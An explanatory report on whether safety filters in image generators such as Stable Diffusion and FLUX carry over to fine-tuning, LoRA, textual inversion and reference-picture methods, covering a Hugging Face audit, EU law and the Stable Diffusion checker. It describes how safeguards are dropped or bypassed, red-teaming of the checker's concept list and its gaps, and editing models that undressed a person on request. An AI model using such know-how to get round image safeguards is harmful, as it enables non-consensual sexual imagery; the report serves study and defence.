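# Whether safety filters in text-to-image models carry over to personalisation and stylisation methods built on them

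## What safeguards do image generators have, and how are the models adapted?

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some of these models run only on their developers' servers. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the model draws) and run the model on their own computer. Open-weight models include Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and several of Black Forest Labs' FLUX models.

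People who download such a model often adapt it to draw things it has not learned well enough to draw, such as their own dog, a particular face or the style of one illustrator. The pretrained model they start from is called the base model. Personalisation teaches it a particular person, object or animal from a few images, and stylisation makes it draw in a chosen visual style.

Developers add safeguards to base models, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from producing harmful images. These images include sexual pictures of real people made without their consent, child sexual abuse material, gore, and pictures meant to mislead. Some safeguards are separate programs and others are part of the model's weights. Adaptation affects the two kinds very differently because of how the model makes a picture.

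### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion and FLUX are diffusion models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains diffusion as two opposite processes. The first gradually adds random noise to a picture until nothing of it remains. The second, which the model has to learn, turns noise into a picture, forming rough shapes first and fine detail later.

For training, the developer takes a captioned picture, adds a known amount of noise, and has a neural network estimate what that noise was. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink the average squared error,

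E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise the developer really added, z_t the noisy picture at step t, c the encoded caption, and ε_θ the estimate that the network makes with its current weights θ. On full-size pictures this is very expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cut the cost by first compressing each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, from which a decoder can rebuild the picture with little visible loss. The diffusion model then works only on latents. Stable Diffusion follows this design, and it makes a picture in four steps:

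1. The text encoder, a separate network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding, and turns these into a code that represents the whole prompt.
2. The program fills an empty latent with random noise.
3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, taking the encoded prompt into account, and the program subtracts a little of the estimate. It does this again and again, typically about fifty times.
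4. The decoder expands the cleaned latent into a full-size picture.

The prompt enters the third step through cross-attention. Each spot in the latent produces a query, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The spot then takes in the values of the tokens whose keys best match its query. Self-attention works the same way between spots in the picture, which helps keep the picture coherent.

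One more piece of arithmetic matters for safety. At each step the network usually makes two estimates, one with the prompt, ε(z, p), and one without, ε(z). The program exaggerates the difference between them:

ε(z) + s · (ε(z, p) − ε(z))

In classifier-free guidance, a larger guidance scale s makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Developers can use the same method to steer the image away from particular content.

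FLUX models work slightly differently. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict a velocity, which is the direction from picture to noise along a straight line. The model generates a picture by starting from noise and following that line backwards. Lai and colleagues show that describing generation this way is mathematically equivalent to describing it as noise removal.

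The weights hold everything the model can draw, but no one can read or edit them like a catalogue, so a developer cannot remove nudity by deleting an entry. The text encoder, which converts words into numbers that the denoising network can use, has its own weights, often from an earlier project with different training data.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can filter inappropriate images out of the training data. According to *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on 2.32 billion captioned web images, including those the dataset's compilers had marked as possibly inappropriate. For version 2.0, the developers filtered out sexual and nude images before training the diffusion model, but the text encoder had already been trained on other data. Schramowski and colleagues had found that version 1.4 often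 generated nudity from innocuous prompts that named a nationality. Filtering made this less common in version 2.0 but did not eliminate it.

Filtering has since become broader. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes removing several categories of nude and pornographic images and, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, known child abuse material. The broader filter reflects a concern that a model that has learned two lawful things separately may be able to combine them into an unlawful image.

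The next safeguard is safety training, in which the developer changes the weights of a working model to suppress some kind of content. When the target is a single named concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style, researchers call this concept erasure or unlearning. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual objective as a sum of two terms. One falls as the model gets worse at producing harmful content, and the other penalises any loss of quality on everything else. This objective scores the model as it stands at the end of safety training and has no term for how the weights will change if somebody trains them further.

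Black Forest Labs put its FLUX.2 models through several rounds of safety training and had an outside firm, Cinder, attack them with nearly 4,000 prompts. The released models showed 77 to 98 percent fewer vulnerabilities than their own earlier versions. For the older FLUX.1 Kontext, Batifol and colleagues mention classifier-based filtering and adversarial training to prevent sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, but report no results for either method.

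Guidance leaves the weights as they are and steers each picture while the model is making it. Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that gave Schramowski and colleagues their title, adds a third estimate to the two in the formula above. It is the network's estimate for a written list of unwanted things, among them hate, violence, nudity and self-harm. At every step the program compares this estimate with the one for the user's prompt, number by number. Wherever the prompt seems to be pulling towards the unwanted list, the program subtracts a correction γ:

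ε(z) + s · (ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ)

Elsewhere γ is zero, so a harmless picture should change little. To test the guidance, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written and that were likely to give inappropriate results. They generated ten images from each and used two automatic classifiers to identify inappropriate images. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39 percent of the time. Guidance at four increasing strengths reduced this to 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent. The classifiers have a false alarm rate of roughly 9 percent, so most of the images still flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless.

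Guidance can steer a model away from violence only if the model has learned to represent it, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all violent material from training data. Yet adding guidance to version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, worked better still, so in that case filtering had evidently not removed what guidance requires.

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) intervenes earlier, on the encoded prompt. It defines an unsafe region as the space spanned by the embeddings of a list of unwanted keywords. It then drops each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the rest lies from that region. If dropping a token moves the prompt markedly further away, that token was carrying unwanted meaning, so the program removes the unsafe component from its embedding. SAFREE also decides how many generation steps should use the cleaned prompt, and weakens the image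 features tied to the original prompt's unsafe wording. Yoon and colleagues report 22 percent less unsafe content than other methods that need no training, across five test sets.

How far do such results travel? Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, ran both methods on several base models against Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards, and used a nudity classifier to count successes. The figures for two of the base models:

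| Base model | No guidance | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| FLUX.1 | 73% | 65% | 72% |

SAFREE had almost no effect on FLUX.1 in tests by Park and colleagues. Another implementation might do better, since they were comparing rival methods with their own, had to write the FLUX.1 versions themselves, and call this part of their work preliminary. But a guidance method can evidently lose most of its effect when it is moved from one base model to another, even before personalisation.

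Two further safeguards run alongside the model. A prompt filter inspects the user's text before generation starts, and an image checker inspects the finished picture and can withhold it. Stable Diffusion came with an image checker, a classifier that screens for sexual content. Filtering prompts is harder, at least from the wording alone. Of the risky prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected, a standard text classifier flagged only 1.5 percent as toxic, and a prompt's toxicity correlated only weakly with how inappropriate its images were.

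A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request, so it can set rules and enforce them. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev*, an unaltered copy of the developer's description of that model, lists filters on prompts, uploaded images and outputs for the hosted version, plus bans for users who repeatedly break the rules. For the downloadable version, the developer has to rely on the licence. The download includes filters, the licence requires users to run them or review images by hand, and Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to check. A licence backed by occasional checks is a much weaker safeguard than a filter on the developer's own server. Li and colleagues point out that anyone can easily remove an external filter once a model is open, which is much of the case for building safety into the weights.

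### How people adapt a model

Full fine-tuning, the oldest way to adapt a model, continues the base model's training on a smaller set of images with the same noise-estimating objective. Every weight can change, and the result is a complete new model as large as the original.

DreamBooth, a method developed at Google (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), adapts a model to a specific subject using three to five photographs. The user captions each photograph with a rare string of characters and an ordinary class word, such as "dog". Fine-tuning ties the string to the dog in the photographs, and the user can then put the string in any prompt to generate that dog. Ruiz and colleagues got the best likeness by training all layers of the model, which took about five minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

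Training everything on so few pictures has a side effect that bears directly on safeguards. The model slowly forgets how to draw other dogs, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Their remedy is to have the original model draw a large number of ordinary dogs beforehand and to mix these into the training, as a second term in the objective:

error on the subject's photographs + λ · error on the model's own pictures of the class

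Even harmless personalisation can damage knowledge that it was not meant to change. DreamBooth adds a term to the training objective to prevent this, but the term protects only one class of subject. Nothing in the objective preserves the rest of the model, including any changes that safety training made to the weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and it has since become a common way to adapt image models too. A neural network consists largely of big tables of weights, matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

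W' = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. The correction therefore has r(d + k) numbers to train, while full fine-tuning would change d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8 as an illustration. At those sizes, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or about 0.4 percent. B starts as all zeros, so the correction changes nothing at first.

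The user can store B and A as a small file, called an adapter, and add it to the base weights when needed, swap it for another, or merge it in permanently. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Files that small are easy to share, and sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host large numbers of them. The base weights W₀ stay unchanged on the user's disk, but the model generates the image using W'.

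Textual inversion changes none of the model's weights. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) freeze the denoising network and the text encoder, then search for one new embedding that leads the model to reproduce three to five example images of an object or a style. The embedding acts as a new word that can be used in a sentence like any other. The method can only produce what the frozen model can already draw, and likeness suffers. In a comparison by Ruiz and colleagues on Stable Diffusion, raters preferred DreamBooth for faithfulness to the subject 68 percent of the time and textual inversion 22 percent. Ruiz and colleagues invented DreamBooth themselves, but the gap is wide and helps explain why people go to the trouble of retraining weights.

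The last route needs no training by the user. The user supplies a reference picture when generating an image, and the software feeds it into the model's attention. In *Style Aligned Image Generation via Shared Attention* (2023), the new picture draws on both the reference and itself through self-attention, and so picks up the reference's style. In *HAM*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) process a style reference and a content picture alongside the new image, blending queries, keys and values from both into it. They did this with two generations of Stable Diffusion that have considerably different architectures.

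Some newer base models have personalisation built in. FLUX.1 Kontext turns the reference picture into tokens and appends them to the tokens of the picture it is generating, and its developers trained it on millions of examples to use them. In the developers' own human evaluation, it ranked best at keeping a character recognisable in new scenes. Black Forest Labs (2025) released FLUX.2 dev as an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. It accepts several reference pictures at once, and the company advertises character, object and style reference "without additional training" in the model card. If that continues, a growing share of personalisation will leave the weights unchanged, and the important question will be whether safeguards designed around text also cover pictures that users upload.

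### What "carry over" can mean

A safeguard can carry over in the sense that it is still present, that it still runs, or that it still blocks what it blocked before. These are easy to confuse. Inspecting the files shows whether a safeguard is present. An image checker can be included in a download but never used, so finding out whether it runs requires examining the software people actually use. Testing whether a safeguard still blocks the same things requires giving the model the same prompts before and after adaptation and counting how many outputs are blocked each time.

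Safety training cannot be switched off, because it changes the weights used to generate every image, but tests need to check whether it still works after the model is adapted. Fine-tuning the generator does not change the weights of a separate image checker. The main question there is whether anyone still runs the checker, followed by whether it recognises harmful content in a style unlike the images it was built for.

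The table shows what each route's design implies for each safeguard. These are predictions based on how the parts fit together, and experiments may show that some are wrong.

| Safeguard | Full fine-tuning and DreamBooth | LoRA | Textual inversion | Reference picture, no training | When adaptation omits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Changes: new images enter the weights, filtered or not | Changes: new images shape the adapter | Leaves weights alone | Leaves weights alone, but the reference brings new content | Never, though new material can undercut it |
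| Safety training | Changes the weights that hold it | Leaves W₀ alone, changes the sum W' | Leaves alone, but may not cover the new word | Leaves alone, but may not cover picture inputs | If the user starts from a base model without it |
| Guidance | Leaves the method alone, changes the estimates it uses | Leaves the method alone, changes the estimates it uses | Leaves alone, but the new word may escape its list | Depends on where the reference enters | If the software lacks it |
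| Prompt filter | Leaves alone, but the new string may mean nothing to it | Leaves alone, but may not recognise a trigger word | Leaves alone, but the made-up word means nothing to it | Leaves alone, but it does not see the picture | If the software lacks it |
| Image checker | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | If the software lacks it |
| Rules of a hosted service | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | If the model runs anywhere else |

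SAFREE cleans the encoded prompt, from which cross-attention takes its keys and values. The method of He and colleagues replaces those keys and values with ones from the style reference. Anyone combining the two would have to apply the cleaning to the style reference as well, or much of its effect would be lost. Uploaded pictures are also a problem for safety training that used only text prompts. Black Forest Labs evidently anticipated this, since Cinder's attacks on FLUX.2 included requests to alter uploaded photographs of people as well as plain text prompts.

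The developer, Black Forest Labs, provides no such test for the two columns on fine-tuning and LoRA. It acknowledges that its evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", and names fine-tuning and LoRA as examples. It expects its embedded safeguards to be harder to get round than those of other models, and relies on sites that host adapters to catch malicious ones.

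## Do the people who adapt a model keep its filters?

People who adapt a model often don't keep its filters when the choice is theirs. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited popular image and video apps on Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing open models, and found that 3 percent of the apps checked the pictures they produced and none checked what users typed or uploaded. Not all of these apps run adapted models, but their developers face the same choice as anyone who puts an adapted model online. When a hosting company runs the filter itself, adapted versions of a model can get the same filtering as the original.

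### Who decides whether a filter runs

An adapter file contains only changes to the model's weights. Prompt filters and image checkers are separate programs, so an adapter can't include them.

Whether an adapted model has a filter depends on the software used to run it, which can differ from user to user. For example, if someone trains a LoRA on an illustrator's drawings and posts it online, one person may load it into a program that runs an image checker on every picture, while another loads the same file into a program that has no checker. The person who made the LoRA has no say in which program they use.

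A hosted service works differently because the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers upload their photographs, and the company either fine-tunes the model on them or feeds them straight into the model. Every picture passes through the company's software before the customer gets it, so the company can apply the same image checker to the base model and to every customer's version of it. If the company chooses to run one, customers can't remove it, because they never have the program that runs it.

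Hugging Face's "Spaces" fall between these two. A Space is a small app, typically a free demo, that anyone can use in a browser. It runs on Hugging Face, but its creator wrote the code and so decided whether to include a filter. The site had about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, alongside more than 2.9 million models. People who couldn't install a model themselves can use one through a Space, so its creator's decision about filters affects far more people than a hobbyist's decision at home.

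### What the audit of Hugging Face found

Bouchaud and Semenzin did their audit for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. On June 25, 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of every Space that produced images or video and judge whether the code moderated inputs or outputs. A letter by Senator Margaret Wood Hassan from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) puts the number of Spaces reviewed at nearly 500, so three percent is about fifteen Spaces.

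Most of those few Spaces used the image checker that came with Stable Diffusion. The code runs the checker on each new picture, and if the picture is flagged, the user sees a message suggesting another idea. So a base model's filter can carry over to another developer's app if that developer connects it.

The 3 percent figure may not hold for adapted models alone, because popular Spaces also include plain base models and Bouchaud and Semenzin don't give separate figures for the two. People who adapt models might be more or less careful than other Space authors.

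A review of source code can also miss filters that sit elsewhere. A Space might send each prompt to a commercial service that does its own filtering, or rely on a software library that runs a checker by default. In both cases the author's code could contain no sign of moderation. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore limit their result to what authors had implemented in the code of their Spaces. They also left out private and restricted Spaces, and they acknowledge that the language model may have misjudged some of the code. Even if it had overlooked as many filtered Spaces as it found, however, the share would still be only about 6 percent.

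A missing filter would matter less if the model itself refused harmful requests. To test whether models do, Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the ones behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain one-sentence prompt to undress that person. Seven of the nine models did so.

Hassan's letter and some of the press coverage describe this as a test of nine Spaces, but Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they prompted the models. A test of a model measures the protection stored in its weights and may bypass any filter in the app built on it. Together with the code review, the result suggests that many popular editing apps have little protection of either kind. The test covered only nine models and used a single request. It shows that most of them lacked protection against the simplest kind of abuse, but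 not how often they would comply with other requests.

These were editing models, which take a photograph and change it as the user asks. They can reproduce a specific person's face and body from one uploaded picture, without fine-tuning. A filter on typed prompts could catch an explicit request, but only a check on the uploaded picture could detect, for example, that it shows a child before the model starts. None of the audited Spaces had either kind of check in its code.

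Bouchaud and Semenzin wanted to find out how often people make such requests. No record of real prompts on Hugging Face existed, so they set up their own image-editing Spaces there and logged what people submitted. The Spaces never generated anything and returned an error message every time. In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, to sort the requests and checked a sample of its classifications by hand.

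Sexual requests made up 73 percent of the total. Of these, 83 percent were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. About three in five of all requests were therefore attempts to sexualise someone in a picture, and about one in four was an ordinary edit such as removing a background. The target was a minor in 6.7 percent of the sexual requests. Public figures and other recognisable people appeared in only 3.6 percent of requests, and the researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real and how many were AI-generated.

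Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. That argument is fair for Spaces that do advertise themselves that way, but the number could be too high for image editing in general. To protect users' privacy, the researchers logged no accounts or addresses, so they could count only requests, not people. Because every request failed, a determined user may well have tried again with different wording and added several entries to the log. Even so, a Space author who leaves out filters can't assume that misuse will be rare.

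### Hosts that filter adapted models

The company Replicate runs image models on its servers for customers, including models that those customers have fine-tuned. According to its documentation page *Safety checking*, as of January 2025, Replicate turns on a safety checker for pictures made through its website with SDXL (a later model in the Stable Diffusion family), Flux, and "all derivative fine-tunes" of both. If someone fine-tunes SDXL on photographs of their dog, the checker runs when anyone uses that model on the website, even if the person who fine-tuned it doesn't know the checker exists.

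But customers can turn the checker off if they reach the model through the API, the connection that lets one program send requests to another. Replicate allows this because the checker sometimes blocks harmless pictures and some customers would rather use their own checker or another company's. Developers normally use an API to build apps on a hosted model. So although Replicate could filter everything a fine-tuned model produces on its servers, it requires the filter only on its website and lets developers who build products on the same model decide for their users.

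The large consumer services give their customers less choice about filters. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse the kind of request that seven of the nine models carried out, but her article does not describe a side-by-side test. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a refusal comes from a filter or from the model's training. Both services keep the weights, the uploaded photographs and the finished pictures on company servers, as Black Forest Labs does with its hosted version of FLUX.2. A user who personalises a picture there, for example by uploading a photograph of a friend, never receives any part of the system that could run without the company's filters.

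### What researchers say about the filters they inherit

Researchers who publish new ways to control an image model often build on Stable Diffusion, so they face the same decision about its checker. He, Salakhutdinov and Kolter (2023) explain their choice in *Localized Text-to-Image Generation For Free via Cross Attention Control*. Their method lets a user say what should appear in each part of a picture, and can give different parts different styles. It restricts which words of the prompt each region attends to during generation, without changing the model's weights.

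In a statement on the method's possible social effects, He and colleagues acknowledge that, like Stable Diffusion, it could produce violent and sexual images without a safeguard. They add that malicious users could use it to make misinformation, discriminatory pictures and copies of copyrighted work. They run Stable Diffusion's image checker on the results to "partially mitigate these problems".

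In their paper, He and colleagues report no test of how well the checker works. Their experiments measure the placement and colour of objects, the realism of the pictures, and the time taken to make them. The test prompts describe everyday scenes with objects other than people in the marked regions, city streets, and pairs of coloured objects, such as a blue backpack and a red chair. These prompts could at most have shown whether the checker flags harmless pictures, and the paper doesn't report how many it flagged.

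Their assumption is still reasonable for sexual images. The method changes how the model generates an image, but the checker examines only the finished image, so it should classify a nude photograph made this way much as it would any other. The word "partially" is accurate because the checker offers little protection against the other harms they list. It screens for sexual content, so convincing misinformation would normally pass.

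A prompt filter would have been easier to bypass by accident. The method from He and colleagues joins the main caption to a separate description for each region and gives the model the combined text. A filter that checked only the caption would miss the region descriptions. The same could happen with any method that gives users another way to tell the model what to draw. The fix is to filter everything that reaches the model.

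Such a promise also doesn't bind other people who use the method. He and colleagues promise to include a safeguard in the code they release and to maintain their demonstration. But one of the method's advertised advantages is that other people can add it to an existing model in a few lines of code, and they can leave the checker out. This is one paper, about controlling layout more than style or likeness, so it can't show how common such statements are or how often researchers back them with tests.

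### What hosts and licences require

Some developers' licences, such as the one for FLUX.2 dev, require people to run filters or review pictures by hand. But the Hugging Face audit didn't sort Spaces by licence, so its results don't show how many authors were breaking such a rule and how many had never been under one.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The policy does not require image-editing Spaces to include a safety checker, and its enforcement depends on Hugging Face finding violations. Bouchaud and Semenzin found models on the site built specifically to undress people in photographs, and posts in which users compared undressing services by quality and cost. Searching for demos with an adult-content tag brought up working tools.

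Hassan's letter relays Hugging Face's reply to its critics from an article in *WIRED*. The company acknowledged a "gap" in how widely developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

The second point has some merit. Outside developers write the code for Spaces, and each Space can take in text and return images in its own way, so there may be no single place where Hugging Face could attach a filter. But a host can also test the apps themselves. On August 5, a week after its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) came out, AI Forensics announced on the project page a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce intimate images of a person without consent. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that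 could. This suggests that the company could find many of the apps that most need a filter and then require their developers to add one. It doesn't refute the company's claim, though, since testing an app from time to time is a much smaller job than inspecting every request.

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, sent her letter to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, on July 30. She asked what review a Space goes through before it becomes public, how many tools Hugging Face has removed, and whether the company has ever tried to filter prompts or outputs and, if so, exactly what technical limits it ran into. She also asked whether Hugging Face, the operator of the Space, the developer of the underlying model, or some other supplier is responsible for preventing misuse. She set a deadline of August 20.

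Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, the French high commissioner for children, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the French service for reporting illegal content.

Doubts about the company's enforcement have continued, and extend beyond pictures. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Stokel-Walker was concerned about cyberattacks. Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for that purpose, but many others remained.

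### What EU law now requires

Since December 2, 2026, leaving out safeguards can be illegal in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent.

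The ban treats the people who supply a system differently from those who use it. Suppliers, whom the AI Act calls providers, break the law in either of two cases:

1. Generating the banned material is what the system is for.
2. The banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works, users can get it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

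Users, or deployers, break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

The second case is the one that bears on inherited filters. Someone with no bad intentions might put an editing model online with a harmless watercolour adapter and no filters. But if the model will also undress a person in a photograph when a user simply asks, that outcome is easy to foresee and reproduce, and the person who put the model online may be breaking the law. The seven models that complied with AI Forensics' request seem to fit this description. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether a particular Space does, and Bouchaud and Semenzin expressly draw no legal conclusions.

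Providers can choose their safeguards under the law. The regulation's preamble mentions prompt guardrails, content filters, cleaned training data, training a model to refuse, restrictions on use, and ways to detect and report abuse. A provider could therefore try to comply without a separate filter by relying on safeguards in the model itself. The chosen safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They should also take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them that need no significant technical modification. A developer whose only safeguard is a checker that downloaders can easily leave out may struggle to meet that standard.

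Much will depend on what counts as a "significant modification", which the article containing the ban does not define. Suppose a base model can't draw nudity until somebody fine-tunes it on a large set of new images. The developer could reasonably argue that this person has taken on the responsibility by changing the model so much. That argument is harder to make if users only have to download a ready-made adapter and pick it from a menu. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

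It is also unclear how the ban applies to people who share adapters. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital-rights site, argues that someone who makes a LoRA for undressing people is the provider of a banned system, and that uploading it to a platform available in the EU is illegal. He notes that the AI Act's usual open-source exemption does not cover banned systems. But he says it is not obvious that sharing weights alone falls under the ban as supplying a finished system does. The regulation refers throughout to AI systems, and a LoRA file generates nothing until someone adds it to a base model. The text therefore does not clearly support his firmer claim about adapters.

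Alexandersson also reads the ban as covering a private individual who makes such pictures on a home computer. This reading is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. As he says, national criminal law will usually deal with these cases.

Many harmful pictures fall outside the ban, including gore and political misinformation. It covers intimate images of adults only if they are realistic, and the preamble excludes cartoonish ones. An app that turns a photograph of a real woman into an obviously cartoonish nude would probably not be covered by this part of the law. Stylisation apps may therefore have a weaker legal duty to filter than apps that produce photorealistic images.

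The position of hosts such as Hugging Face is less certain than that of app developers. Alexandersson expects the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content, to affect sites that store models, but he can't say how many files they will remove as a result. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had used the act to request information from Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. People use these services to find finished apps, and none of them specialises in hosting models.

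Two months earlier, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, urged the EU to extend its rules to the misuse of open-weight models and to require hosts to look for problems. They had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found sexual deepfakes depicting or associated with about one in six of the women. They write that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. Rules that reach only app stores and the largest platforms would miss much of it.

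National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Fines this large give companies a strong reason to filter. Alexandersson expects companies to block lawful pictures as a precaution, and he thinks some users will turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers in other countries. AI Forensics collected its sample of Spaces five months before the ban took effect, so repeating the code review would be a simple way to find out whether more authors now include a filter.

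## Which offensive or misleading images does a retained filter still block?

If an app developer keeps Stable Diffusion's image checker, the checker will still block many of the sexual images an adapted model makes, although it is less accurate on AI-generated images than on ordinary photographs. It checks only for nudity and sex, so violent images, hateful images and false images of real people get through. Newer checkers also cover violence, but those that researchers have tested on hateful images make many mistakes. No checker can tell from an image alone whether the person in it consented or whether the event it shows happened.

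### How Stable Diffusion's checker works

The checker relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns text into one. Training pulled each picture's embedding towards that of its caption, so the embedding of a horse photograph ends up close to that of the words "a horse". A program can therefore estimate whether a picture shows something by measuring how close the picture's embedding is to that of a description.

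Stable Diffusion's developers published the checker's code in 2022 without explaining it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it does:

1. Once the model has finished a picture, CLIP turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The program compares this embedding with three stored ones that stand for depictions of children. If the picture is close to any of them, the program makes the next step stricter.
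3. It compares the picture with 17 stored embeddings of unwanted concepts, each of which has its own threshold.
4. If the picture's similarity to even one of the 17 is above the threshold, the user gets a black square instead of the picture.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the results. The denominator multiplies the embeddings' lengths. The fraction equals 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

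In this example, the embeddings and thresholds are invented, and each embedding has three numbers instead of 768. The model has generated an image of children building a sandcastle on a crowded beach.

- The picture's embedding is (1, 2, 2), which has length 3.
- The stored concept for nudity is (6, −3, 2), which has length 7. The similarity is (6 − 6 + 4) / (3 × 7) = 4/21, or 0.190. The threshold is 0.195, so the picture would normally pass.
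- The stored concept for children is (−3, −2, 6), also of length 7. The similarity is (−3 − 4 + 12) / 21 = 5/21, or 0.238. This is above that concept's threshold of 0.220, so the program lowers the nudity threshold by 0.01, to 0.185.
- Since 0.190 is above 0.185, the program blocks the picture.

The beach scene is harmless, so this is a false alarm. The designers evidently accepted more false alarms on pictures of children so that the filter would miss fewer abusive ones.

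The filter examines only the finished picture, so it checks an adapted model's output for the same 17 concepts as the base model's, with the same gaps.

### What the checker covers

The developers stored the 17 concepts as embeddings and did not publish the words behind them, saying this would limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and came close on the other two. A list they later found in another project's files confirmed their work. All 17 phrases refer to nudity or sex.

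In tests by Rando and colleagues, the checker did not block any violence or gore, even when the victim was a child. Its stricter treatment of pictures of children only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts, so it does not affect violent images. They also found no limit on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time in its image generator, DALL·E.

The checker blocked many straightforward requests for sexual pictures, but some got through. One prompt produced explicit images that passed the checker about half the time. Rando and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure the overall failure rate.

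They also found that the checker blocked harmless pictures. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP had apparently learned to place pictures of Trump near one of the unwanted concepts. This small test covered only one prompt, but it suggests a problem for personalisation. Someone who adapts a model to their own face could have harmless pictures blocked because of where CLIP places that face, while the same prompts might work for other people.

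### What newer checkers cover

That checker dates from 2022, and developers now have broader options. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a checker from Google built on a vision-language model, meaning a language model that also takes pictures as input. The user supplies a picture and a written rule, and the checker estimates how likely the picture is to break the rule. It comes with rules against sexually explicit images, violence and gore, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons, and users can also write their own.

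Google tested it on about 500 images for each rule:

| Rule | Harmful images missed | False alarms among images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| Dangerous content | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Violence and gore | 9.6% | 19.7% |

These results are good, but the test images came from the same Google image-generating process that supplied training images. Google also relabelled images from *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) to match its own rules and tested ShieldGemma 2 on them. The model wrongly flagged 4.1 percent of harmless images as violent and 11.3 percent as dangerous. Its F1 score for sexual images was 64.2 percent, compared with 88.6 percent on Google's own images.

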